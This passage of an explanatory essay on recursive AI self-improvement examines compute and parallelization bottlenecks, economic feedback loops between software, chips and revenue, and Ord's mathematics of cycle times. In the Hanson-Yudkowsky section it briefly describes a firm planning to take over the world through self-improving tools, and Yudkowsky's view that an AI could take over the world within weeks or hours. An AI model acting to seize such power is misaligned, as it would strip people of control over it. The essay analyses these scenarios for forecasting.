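The factor *x* accounts for learning from smaller tests. If a lab can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of full size, *x* is 1,000. With this change, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would not improve the software at all.

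The answer depends on whether computing power is measured in calculations or in near-frontier experiments, because their prices moved in opposite directions. If, hypothetically, calculations became half as expensive while frontier runs grew tenfold, an experiment that had to keep up with the frontier would cost five times as much. In the data, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages and labs used far more of it per employee, which looks like replacing staff with cheap chips. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and labs still spent a growing share of their money on them, so they probably can't do without them.

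One result favours the experiment-based version. If the simpler model were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have left the estimate unchanged, but it removed the effect entirely. Whitfill has also pointed out in an online comment that if better algorithms let each chip do more, computing power was getting cheaper faster than the paper assumed, and the simpler model's estimate of 2.58 is wrong.

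The near-zero estimate also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every lab in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, although it is one of the two inputs they are trying to compare.

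The one-third ratio also seems inconsistent with Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's development compute in the same year. Much of what The Information counted as training was probably experimental. A wrong ratio would matter little if it stayed constant, but OpenAI's spending in 2025 suggests that it can change a lot in a year. Cunningham and eight colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

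### Ideas that pay off only on bigger computers

Computing power could limit the loop in another way, because some better algorithms help little without larger training runs. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

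Researchers started with a small modern transformer, replaced its improved components with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more computing power it needed to perform equally well. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped.

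Gundlach and colleagues accounted for much of the gap between a 7.9-fold gain and a 22,000-fold gain by training LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain from the switch to an early form of the transformer. Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between model size and training data, contributed a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could reconstruct.

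The transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing after 2017 simply because training budgets grew, by a factor of about 4.1 a year. So even if nobody had a new idea, algorithms would seem to improve every year when compared with the LSTM, but not when compared with the transformer. This strengthens the suspicion that historical estimates of *r* are too high.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what this could mean for a lab with fixed chips. Capability, *C*, depends on algorithmic efficiency, *A*, and training compute, *T*:

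*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the lab lacks the computing power to use the better algorithms. Once *A* reaches 100, the loop strength is zero while *T* stays at 100, however quickly AI researchers find new ideas. The lab can still use those ideas later. If it doubles *T* to 200 after *A* has reached 1,000, capability quadruples to 40,000.

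Real progress is less extreme. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from Gundlach's team that training algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, so small runs still benefited. The transformers in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so applying the results to 2023 requires a very long extrapolation. The reconstruction also leaves out better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, because published estimates of their value were too uncertain.

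Labs may also have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have them. A lab that didn't expect to get more chips would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid self-improvement might still be feasible if research changed direction in this way. The record can't show how much a lab would find, since no frontier lab has had to work under such a limit for long.

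### Work that AI does not speed up

A loop can also weaken because AI improves only part of the work. If building a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI makes only one of them cheaper, the total cost can never fall by more than half.

| Cost of the improved process | Cost of the other process | Total cost | Improvement on the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.82 times |
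| 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.09 times |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.001 | 1.01 times |

The first tenfold gain makes the whole only about 1.8 times cheaper, and later gains can never make it more than twice as cheap as it was at the start. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) generalizes this using three quantities: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In the example, AI's productivity rises a thousandfold, but the bottleneck cancels almost all of the benefit.

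The same arithmetic produces a temporary acceleration. The improved process makes up half the total cost at first, so a 1 per cent gain in its efficiency raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 per cent. After the first tenfold gain, the process makes up only 9 per cent of the cost, and another 1 per cent gain raises overall efficiency by about 0.09 per cent. If the loop strength was 2 at the start, it would now be about 0.36. Progress that had been accelerating would begin to slow, although the AI was still getting better at its part of the work.

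This is one cause of what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts; the other is a low natural limit on improvement, as with kernels. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test. Forethought likewise expects the fastest loops to saturate quickly if nothing else improves, because they cover only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research.

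People can also be the bottleneck. In Burtsev's model, only part of each potential gain makes it through review, testing and training into the next AI model. That fraction can fall as AI produces more work, because human reviewers and experiments can't keep up. A lab whose staff review AI's work efficiently may still carry more of the gains into the next model than a fully autonomous system whose results often fail their tests.

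A spurt can still have lasting effects. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the loop amplifies itself only weakly, and this amplification ends long before AI reaches a threshold representing broad competence. The system still reaches that threshold in 12.9 years, compared with 24 years without the feedback. Burtsev chose the simulation's numbers for illustration, so the results aren't a forecast.

### How many researchers can work at once

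Even if AI does every task, a lab may be unable to use all its researchers at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that economists' usual formula wrongly omits this limit. Unlike a second factory, which doubles the supply of robots, a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds almost nothing. Extra researchers, human or AI, help only if the lab can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time, and combine the results.

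Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No matter how many engineers there are, they can't double productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Better tools can relax this limit. An accurate simulator of the production line, for example, would let the engineers test many changes at once.

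He calls such tools parallelization technology and treats it as a separate input to research. Effective research effort is the smaller of the number of researchers a lab has and the number it can use at once. If parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as the supply of researchers, the usual forecasts still hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. An explosion on fixed inputs still requires an *r* above one, but that is no longer sufficient.

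AI research faces at least two such limits. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't make any run shorter. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) had already suggested that a growing AI workforce might do the easily divided tasks first, leaving work that is harder to divide.

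In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), ten specialised agents completed 18.15 trials an hour, compared with 2.26 for a single agent. That is about 80 per cent of the tenfold increase that perfect scaling would give, but the count doesn't measure how many trials were worth running.

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes agents improving a program that reads XML files. When nobody assigned them tasks, they often did the same work, and two separately added the same check for duplicate attributes. When another agent assigned the tasks, one worker's gains could guide what the others did next. In *ResearchGym* (2026), when agents could launch several training runs at once, they spent their time fixing coordination failures and got worse results than when they ran one experiment after another.

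A better system for assigning tasks might solve many of these problems, and would be an improvement in parallelization technology. Trammell also expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their complete records. He thinks this could bring a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. But identical copies also tend to share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

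The limit applies mainly to the number of researchers. Trammell accepts that AI could also speed up research by becoming more intelligent, and that developers may eventually build AI teams that think more diversely than human ones. He doesn't claim that parallelization will necessarily delay an intelligence explosion, and says that researchers have barely studied how strong the limit is.

### How the loop might get round these limits

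Labs rarely test an idea at full size, so much depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. A lab that can learn from runs a thousandth of full size gets a thousand times as many useful experiments. But if this factor, which Whitfill and Wu call *x*, stays fixed, it changes only where the loop starts, not whether it explodes. To remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs to large ones. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve extrapolation methods.

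Small experiments have misled researchers before. A 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues gave a recipe for dividing a training budget between model size and data. Later work found that the recipe was wrong, partly because the models behind it were too small. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting it produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023, assuming that labs had been following the old recipe.

But Gundlach's team also detected the transformer's growing advantage using models that were tiny by modern standards. They trained models of several sizes and looked at the trend, because a single small test would have greatly understated the benefit. A lab could screen new ideas in the same way, though it wouldn't know in advance which one would win, as the team did.

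Another reply is that better software reduces the computing power experiments need. If a new method halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, the lab can repeat last year's experiments with half as much. Whitfill and Wu answer that the same method also improves the frontier model. A lab that has to test near the frontier can therefore run no more tests on its chips than before. The disagreement is about how close to the frontier an experiment has to be to be useful.

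A fixed supply of chips might help a little. Near-frontier experiments needed more compute each between 2014 and 2024 because labs kept enlarging their training runs. A lab with no new chips couldn't keep enlarging them for long, so the number of near-frontier experiments it could run would stop falling. If σ is below one, research would still hit a ceiling, but one that no longer kept getting lower.

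Automation may eventually reach the remaining tasks too. In the two-process example, the process that AI hasn't improved makes up 91 per cent of the cost after the first tenfold gain. If AI then makes that process ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by a factor of 5.5, a much bigger improvement than the first. A lab could go through several spurts with slow periods in between, or a single long acceleration if each bottleneck were automated before the gains from the previous one ran out.

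*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which growth slows if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, however productive AI becomes at the rest. Greater capability widens the range of tasks that AI could take over, but in this model it can't sustain exponential growth by itself, because the number of AI researchers stays fixed unless efficiency also improves.

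Chan and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion despite the remaining bottlenecks. This is a weaker result than showing that automating software research alone could cause one. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

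### Evidence that could decide the matter

Much of the missing information is available only inside the labs. Yearly figures for experimental and training compute would replace Whitfill and Wu's one-third assumption and show whether the number of near-frontier experiments has really stayed constant. Measurements of algorithmic progress at several scales would show how much of that progress a lab could expect without larger training runs.

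Cunningham and colleagues would also like to know how much labs spend on running AI researchers, but they found no public figures. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently finds the agents worth the compute, but without the starting share, outsiders can't tell how much the agents now take from experiments.

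A randomised experiment like the one Ho and Whitfill propose could vary labour as well as computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of people to reduce the cost. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Labour and computing power are complements if doubling either alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, and close substitutes if the separate gains add up to nearly the combined gain. Managers might guess badly, but they have seen what happens when a project gets more of one and not the other.

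Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period, such as training the small language model NanoGPT as efficiently as possible. This would show whether adding agents mainly produces new ideas or repeats old ones. Existing results on NanoGPT can't show how many agents are too many. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which an agent found cheap improvements at first, then made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agent's result comes from a single run, and the agent may have run out of easy ideas.

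## The view that the outside economy sets the pace

A lab that runs short of computing power for experiments can buy more chips if it has the money. The money comes from customers and investors, and the chips come mostly from other companies' factories. According to the third view, AI progress can't go much faster than these outsiders supply money and chips, however good a lab's own models become at research.

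### The firm that improves its own tools

The argument is older than today's labs. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether an AI could improve itself quickly enough to outpace the rest of the world. Their blog posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson began with ordinary tools, which engineers use to improve other tools. These improvements can form a circle in which A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. He imagined a firm called UberTool that claimed to have found an especially good circle. It planned to keep its main improvements to itself, use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, and repeat the process until it could more or less take over the world. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan was reasonable.

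One difficulty for UberTool is that tools in the rest of the economy also improve each other. An ordinary toolmaker buys parts, machines and software from specialised suppliers who keep improving them, and it learns from its customers what to fix. UberTool gives up much of this help by working mainly for itself. To get ahead, its few tools would have to improve each other faster than everyone else's do.

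Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could supply tools for making better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, videoconferencing, email and a forerunner of the web. The team had as good a chance as any of outrunning its rivals this way, but as Hanson points out in *Friendly Teams*, its inventions don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of toolmakers and users.

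Engelbart's loop eventually ran. Engineers now design computer chips on networked computers with mice and windows, and the chips go into better computers. But the loop involved a whole industry and ran over several decades, and his own team got no lasting lead from it.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had left the most important part of the loop unchanged. A mouse makes it easier to edit a document, but the next invention still has to come from a human brain that works no better than before. In Yudkowsky's bond example, the team's gains would be like interest that can hardly be reinvested. An AI that improves its own thinking would use the improved thinking on every later problem, including how to improve itself again. Programmers can also copy an AI, edit it and run it on faster chips, which they can't do with a human brain.

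Yudkowsky also thought that Hanson, who had mentioned farming and industry, should compare AI with larger inventions. He considered farming too low a standard for something on the scale of the first human brains, and he saw no reason why an invention much bigger than farming should have smaller effects. Human intelligence is the precedent that best supports his view, since our ancestors got ahead of chimpanzees without needing them as suppliers or customers. He took seriously the possibility that an AI could become able to take over the world within weeks or even hours.

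The human precedent also partly supports Hanson. Early humans learned from each other, and even with their brains they needed many generations of shared discoveries to develop anything like modern technology. The disagreement is about whether an AI needs a comparable community, and whether that community can exist inside one company.

Today's labs differ from both UberTool and Yudkowsky's lone AI. They sell their models to the public, spend the proceeds on other firms' chips, and make progress through many small improvements. This looks more like what Hanson describes. But if a lab could run millions of AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate, it could have its own community of toolmakers, which Engelbart never had, though it would still need a supply of chips.

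### Three loops with different delays

The modern form of the argument includes the chip industry in the loop. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three ways AI can help produce better AI.

The software loop is the one inside a lab. Training a new leading model takes about three months, but fine-tuning a model or changing the software around it can take days.

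In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print their circuits. A factory can often start printing a new chip design immediately, but a better printing machine takes longer to have an effect because somebody has to build and install it first. In both cases, the factory then needs many months to print enough new chips to matter.

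The chip production loop increases the number of chips rather than their quality. AI and robots mine the raw materials, then build and run the factories. The extra chips train and run more capable AI. A new factory takes years to build.

Forethought estimates how likely each loop would be to accelerate by itself once AI had fully automated its work. It also estimates how far each could raise effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software using it.

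| Loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating by itself | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | months | 50% | a trillion times |
| Chip technology | many months | 65% | a million times |
| Chip production | years | 80% | 100,000 times |

The figure for chip production counts only energy captured on Earth. Forethought calls all these numbers very rough. The 50 per cent for software, for example, differs from the 60 per cent chance Davidson and Houlden gave that returns to research would start above one.

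The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and factories, then twice as many robots can build twice as much, and even a small improvement in the robots makes output more than double. Scarce raw materials could reduce this gain, though innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past. In chip technology, each doubling of research inputs has historically led to roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Forethought expects fewer from now on, because AI would add only mental work and chips are getting closer to their physical limits.

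The odds for chip production assume that robots do all the physical work, including mining. AI has progressed relatively slowly in robotics, so the loop with the best odds is also the furthest from starting. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, partly because the labs can generate the necessary training data themselves. Chip research would come later because much of the expertise belongs to individual specialists outside the labs, who pass it on to apprentices, and many of the experiments have to happen in the physical world.

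Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress alone may do so together. Forethought estimates a 75 per cent chance that the software and chip technology loops would together accelerate progress, and about a 90 per cent chance that all three loops would. These estimates exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war.

### How chips can rescue a weak software loop

Eth and Davidson's toy model can show why joining the loops helps. In the version where progress fades, successive doublings of software efficiency need 2, 6 and 18 papers, but the number of AI researchers only doubles each time. If the lab also gets more chips during each doubling, it can run more researchers to produce those papers.

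| Growth in chips during each doubling of software | Number of AI researchers | Months each doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 | progress fades |
| 1.5 times | 1, 3, 9 | 2, 2, 2 | progress stays exponential |
| 2 times | 1, 4, 16 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | progress accelerates |

The difficulty of improving the software grows at the same rate in all three rows, but in the last row the extra chips more than make up for it.

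The table's timing is unrealistic, though. Even the middle row requires the lab to have about 11 times as many chips after a year, and the last row requires it to double its stock in two months and again in the next six weeks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. If chips arrive more slowly than the table assumes, each doubling of software takes longer. The joined loops could still accelerate eventually, but how fast would depend on the supply of chips.

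Forethought calls this the gradual scenario. In it, the software and chip technology loops can't accelerate progress even together, but all three loops can. Progress starts at roughly its 2020 to 2024 pace because of the long delays. It eventually becomes extremely fast, with effective compute doubling in months or less, because the physical limits are so distant. Effective compute has recently been doubling about every three months, so only the lower end of that range would be a clear change.

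In a second, bumpy scenario, better software quickly raises effective compute about a thousandfold before returns diminish. Progress then slows until the hardware loops start to drive it. In a third, rapid scenario, better software raises effective compute at least a millionfold within months. That makes AI good enough to shorten the delays in chip research and factory construction, so the hardware loops are already fast when they begin.

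The rapid scenario seriously challenges the view that the outside economy sets the pace, because a much more capable AI might not be limited by today's construction times. Forethought suggests that effective compute could conceivably double every day or so at the theoretical limit, about 100 times as fast as now. Part of its evidence is that a fruit fly population, and so its total number of brains, can double within days. Forethought admits that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a chip can. The comparison suggests that such speeds are physically possible, but it gives little idea of how soon anyone could build a chip factory in a month.

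Who can control the pace also depends on how much of the outside economy the loop needs. A software intelligence explosion would mainly depend on whoever already had the chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States and possibly in one company. If better chips are necessary, firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence too. If the loop also needs mines, factories and power stations on a vast scale, Forethought expects countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, to matter more.

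### When the loops add up to more than one

Cunningham and colleagues combine the internal and outside loops in a single condition. It has three terms:

- **The core software loop.** This is the internal loop on a fixed stock of chips.
- **The loop through training compute and data.** A more capable model raises economic output, which pays for more training compute and produces more data. Both raise capability again, even if nobody finds a better algorithm.
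- **The loop through research compute.** The extra output also pays for chips that run experiments and AI researchers, which find better algorithms sooner.

AI progress accelerates if the three terms add up to more than one. Each term is a product of elasticities, as loop strength is for the core loop. The first and third are also divided by one minus the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. In the earlier example, loop strength was 0.4 and the direct effect was 0.3, so the core term would be 0.4/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.57.

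Suppose, with invented numbers, that the core software loop has a value of 0.6, the loop through training compute and data 0.3, and the loop through research compute 0.2. The software loop would fade if it ran on a fixed stock of chips. Adding the second loop brings the total to 0.9, which is still below the 1 needed for progress to accelerate. All three loops together total 1.1, so progress accelerates, although no single loop is close to 1.

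Both economic loops depend on the same elasticity, which is how much output rises when AI becomes more capable. If a gain in capability raised output by half as much, both terms would halve. The total would fall to 0.85 (0.6 + 0.15 + 0.1), and progress would fade instead.

Output can mean the GDP of a whole economy or the revenue of one AI company, and the evidence for the two is very different. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three. But AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. The loop through a lab's revenue is clearly running already, and it can run without a large effect on GDP.

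But the loop may weaken as it grows. A single lab can buy more chips without much effect on their price. If every lab tries to buy more at once, the price may rise and each extra dollar will buy less computing power. The condition assumes instead that one per cent more output always adds one per cent to the rate at which a lab acquires chips and data.

AI could also get better at research without getting much better at anything customers will pay for. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. A model might get much better at making training code run faster but hardly improve as a lawyer or a nurse. The software loop could then accelerate for a time while the economic loops got no stronger, and the lab would have roughly the same chips as before. Work on narrow capabilities might still improve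 broad ones. For example, an agent trying only to beat a benchmark might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost any job.

### The same feedback at very different speeds

A total above one means that progress accelerates, but it doesn't show how soon. In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, money turns into chips as soon as a lab invests it, although in practice someone may have to build a factory first.

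A rough way to include the delay is to track when each gain leads to further gains through the loops. Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that a gain of 10 points brings 6 more points through software after three months and 5 more through chips after three years (the 0.3 and 0.2 added together).

The software echoes of 10, 6, 3.6, 2.2 and so on add up to 25 points, nearly all within the first year. Then progress almost stops until the chips arrive. The chips add half of the 25 points, and the new software echoes that follow bring the second wave's total to about 31. Each wave is a quarter larger than the one before but comes three years later.

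If the chips also arrived after three months, gains would grow by 10 per cent every three months and more than triple in three years. The feedback is 1.1 in both cases, so the 25 per cent increase is smaller only because the chips take longer to arrive.

With the longer delay, a researcher who studied the lab in its second year would see that a burst of progress had faded, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the feedback was too weak. In the first few months she could make the opposite mistake, because the software loop alone might look like the start of explosive growth. Measurements of the internal loop over a year or two therefore can't show whether the combined loops accelerate.

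Cunningham and colleagues use their data mainly to study the software loop, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. That focus suits forecasts for the next few years, but it would be less suitable for one that extends into the 2030s, when chips from today's investments will have been in use for some time.

### Research fields that speed each other up

Many fields of research across the economy could help AI, and progress in one often helps another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when AI automates research across these connected fields.

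In an invented example with two fields, a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.7 per cent and chip research by 0.3 per cent. A 1 per cent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.8 per cent and software research by 0.4 per cent. Progress in either field would slow if the other stood still. But when both improve by 1 per cent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent (0.7 + 0.4 for software and 0.3 + 0.8 for chips), and both accelerate. With more fields, or totals that differ between fields, progress accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue of the table of effects, a single number that measures the feedback of the whole network, is above one.

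Davidson and his three co-authors find that automation can make up for ideas getting harder to find in two ways. Discoveries in one field help other fields, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, software research is fully automated, along with only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite, within six years. Real growth can't become infinite, so the result is better read as a sign that growth becomes very fast before something outside the model stops it.

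This supports part of the case that the outside economy sets the pace, because a small amount of automation elsewhere can add to what software does alone. But it doesn't suggest that the outside economy has to be slow. Six years would leave time for only a few rounds of factory building. The result also depends on fully automated software research, which no lab has yet. Davidson and his co-authors say bottlenecks don't overturn it if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. People who think unautomated work holds the loop back would question whether AI will take over tasks that fast.

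World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states a similar condition in terms of money. Growth becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. Ordinary investment doesn't have this effect for long. As a firm buys more machines, each one adds less, because the firm needs people to operate them. If AI can replace those people, returns don't have to fall in the same way, and the firm can reinvest the extra output in more AI.

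### Whether the economy can pay

AI research could also become too expensive for the economy to support if productivity doesn't grow fast enough to pay for ever larger investments in it. Cunningham and colleagues call this "running out of GDP", and their co-author Basil Halperin is developing the argument in a separate paper.

If a research budget started at a thousandth of world output and tripled every year while the economy grew by 3 per cent a year, it would exceed the whole of world output by the end of the seventh year. Spending growth would have to slow long before then, because people also need food and housing. Cheaper chips would let the same budget buy more computing power each year, but they would only delay the problem if the budget itself kept tripling.

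If growth in staff and chips has kept AI progress exponential, a slowdown in research spending would eventually slow progress too. Progress could keep its pace if AI raised economic output quickly enough to fund further AI research. Otherwise, a lab would need an internal self-improvement loop that can accelerate on the chips it already has.

But labs don't have to wait for the revenue. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment pays for most of what labs spend. Investors look at a new model, guess what its successors might earn, and pay for the chips in advance. They might even fund a lab that kept its best models to itself, if they believed its internal loop was accelerating. A gain in capability can therefore attract funding long before it increases sales, which makes the outside loop faster than you would expect from sales figures.

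The essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that investors will cover losses for now but argues that somebody eventually has to justify the cost, and that selling AI to the rest of the economy remains an important way to do that. Those sales take time even when the models are good, because firms have to connect the models to old computer systems, satisfy regulators, settle court cases and change how their staff work.

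The essay also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on buying computing power for 2027. Part of him wondered whether tenfold annual growth would continue, but he could not buy a trillion dollars' worth a year on that basis, because the company would go bankrupt if the growth came a year late or was only fivefold. A lab has to commit to its spending before it knows what it will earn, so even with generous investors, the amount of computing power it gets depends on how much it is willing to risk ordering.

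A more radical possibility is that AI systems become each other's customers. In the essay's example, someone asks an AI to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The AI pays a second one to build a data centre, the second pays a third to mine the metals, and the third pays a fourth for a fusion reactor to power the mines. The AIs could pay each other trillions of dollars before anyone bought a dose. Consumer demand would then put no immediate limit on growth, and much of the usual delay between a better model and more chips would disappear.

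The AI systems would still have to dig up the copper, get permission for the reactor and connect it to the grid. They would also be working towards something a person had asked for, so the cure would eventually have to work in human patients. An economy of machines could grow much faster than ours without waiting for consumer demand, but its pace would still depend on how quickly things can be built and tested in the physical world.

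## How long one cycle takes

New chips take months or years to reach a lab, and the internal loop has a delay too. A better training method doesn't help researchers until the lab has trained a model with it, tested that model and put it to work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that this delay affects how explosive the growth can become more than the size of each improvement does.

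### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Most mathematical models of self-improvement make the rate of improvement depend on how capable the AI already is:

*Ȧ* = *f*(*A*)

In Chan and colleagues' formula, for example, *f* raises *A* to a power. Growth is exponential if the power is exactly one, but if it is even slightly higher, *A* reaches infinity on a particular date (a singularity). Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen with a real AI system, though the formula may be accurate for a while before that date.

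With other choices of *f*, growth can outrun every exponential and still be finite at every date.

| Rate of improvement | Growth over time | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | exponential | no |
| *A* log *A* | exponential of an exponential | no |
| *A* log *A* log(log *A*) | three exponentials stacked | no |
| *A*^1.001 | hyperbola | yes |
| *A*² | steeper hyperbola | yes |

A formula leads to a singularity if *A* reaches infinity in a finite time. If *A* grows at rate *f*(*A*), a small gain d*A* takes time d*A*/*f*(*A*), so the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/*f*(*A*) from the starting level upwards. When *f*(*A*) is *A*² and *A* starts at 2, the total is half a unit of time. When *f*(*A*) is *A* log *A*, the total has no limit, so *A* never reaches infinity.

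Ord suggests that *A* log *A* could arise, for example, if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each gets a little more done as the number grows because they learn from each other. He concedes that duplicated work, or ideas getting harder to find, could easily push growth out of this narrow range.

Rising growth rates don't prove that a singularity is coming. A system that improved by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after that would be growing faster than exponentially, but if the pattern continued, its capability would still be finite at every date.

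The choice of scale matters less here than for exponential growth, because if a score goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. But some scores can become infinite without anything very dramatic happening. For example, an AI system's average time between mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes on one set of tasks. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, is somewhat like this. A model with an infinite time horizon might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas.

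### Why steps of fixed length never reach infinity

All these formulas assume that each gain immediately helps produce the next. In a lab, the gains arrive in steps, one for each time round the loop:

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ)

If each step takes at least some fixed time *T*, the lab has completed at most *t*/*T* steps by any date *t*. It started from a finite level and each step added a finite amount, so its level at *t* is still finite, however steeply *f* rises.

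With *f*(*A*) = *A*² again, a starting level of 2 and a cycle of three months, the smooth formula reaches infinity after half a cycle, or about six and a half weeks, before the lab has finished one new model. If capability instead rises once per cycle, it goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 at the end of the year. This growth is extremely fast, but capability remains finite at every date. Ord gets the same result from a smooth equation in which today's progress depends on capability a fixed time ago.

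To reach infinity by a certain date, a lab would need to complete infinitely many cycles before then. The cycles would have to get shorter so quickly that their lengths added up to a finite total, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. For example, if the first cycle took three months and each later one took half as long as the one before, the lab would complete infinitely many cycles in six months (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …).

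Even if cycle times shrink towards zero, the total time can grow without limit. This would happen if the *n*th cycle took 3/*n* months, so that the first four cycles took 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 months. If the *n*th cycle took 3/*n*² months instead, the total would never exceed five months.

Capability also has to grow without limit, but this condition is much easier to meet because the gains can shrink each cycle, as long as their sum is infinite. Ord compares two imaginary loops. The first has enormous gains that grow at every step, but it produces no singularity because its cycles shorten only as 1/*n*. The second produces a singularity despite dwindling gains because its cycles shorten slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01.

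Doubling time can hide this difference. Suppose a lab's cycle always takes three months, and successive models are 2, 4, 16 and 256 times as good as the one before. The doubling time for capability falls from three months to six weeks, then to about three weeks, then to 11 days. A chart of doubling times would seem to be heading for a singularity, even though every cycle took three months.

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If there is a minimum, and each cycle improves the AI by the same percentage, he expects progress to speed up at first as automation shortens the cycle. Once the cycle can't get any shorter, progress would settle into a new, much faster exponential. It would eventually slow as the AI approaches some limit on its capability.

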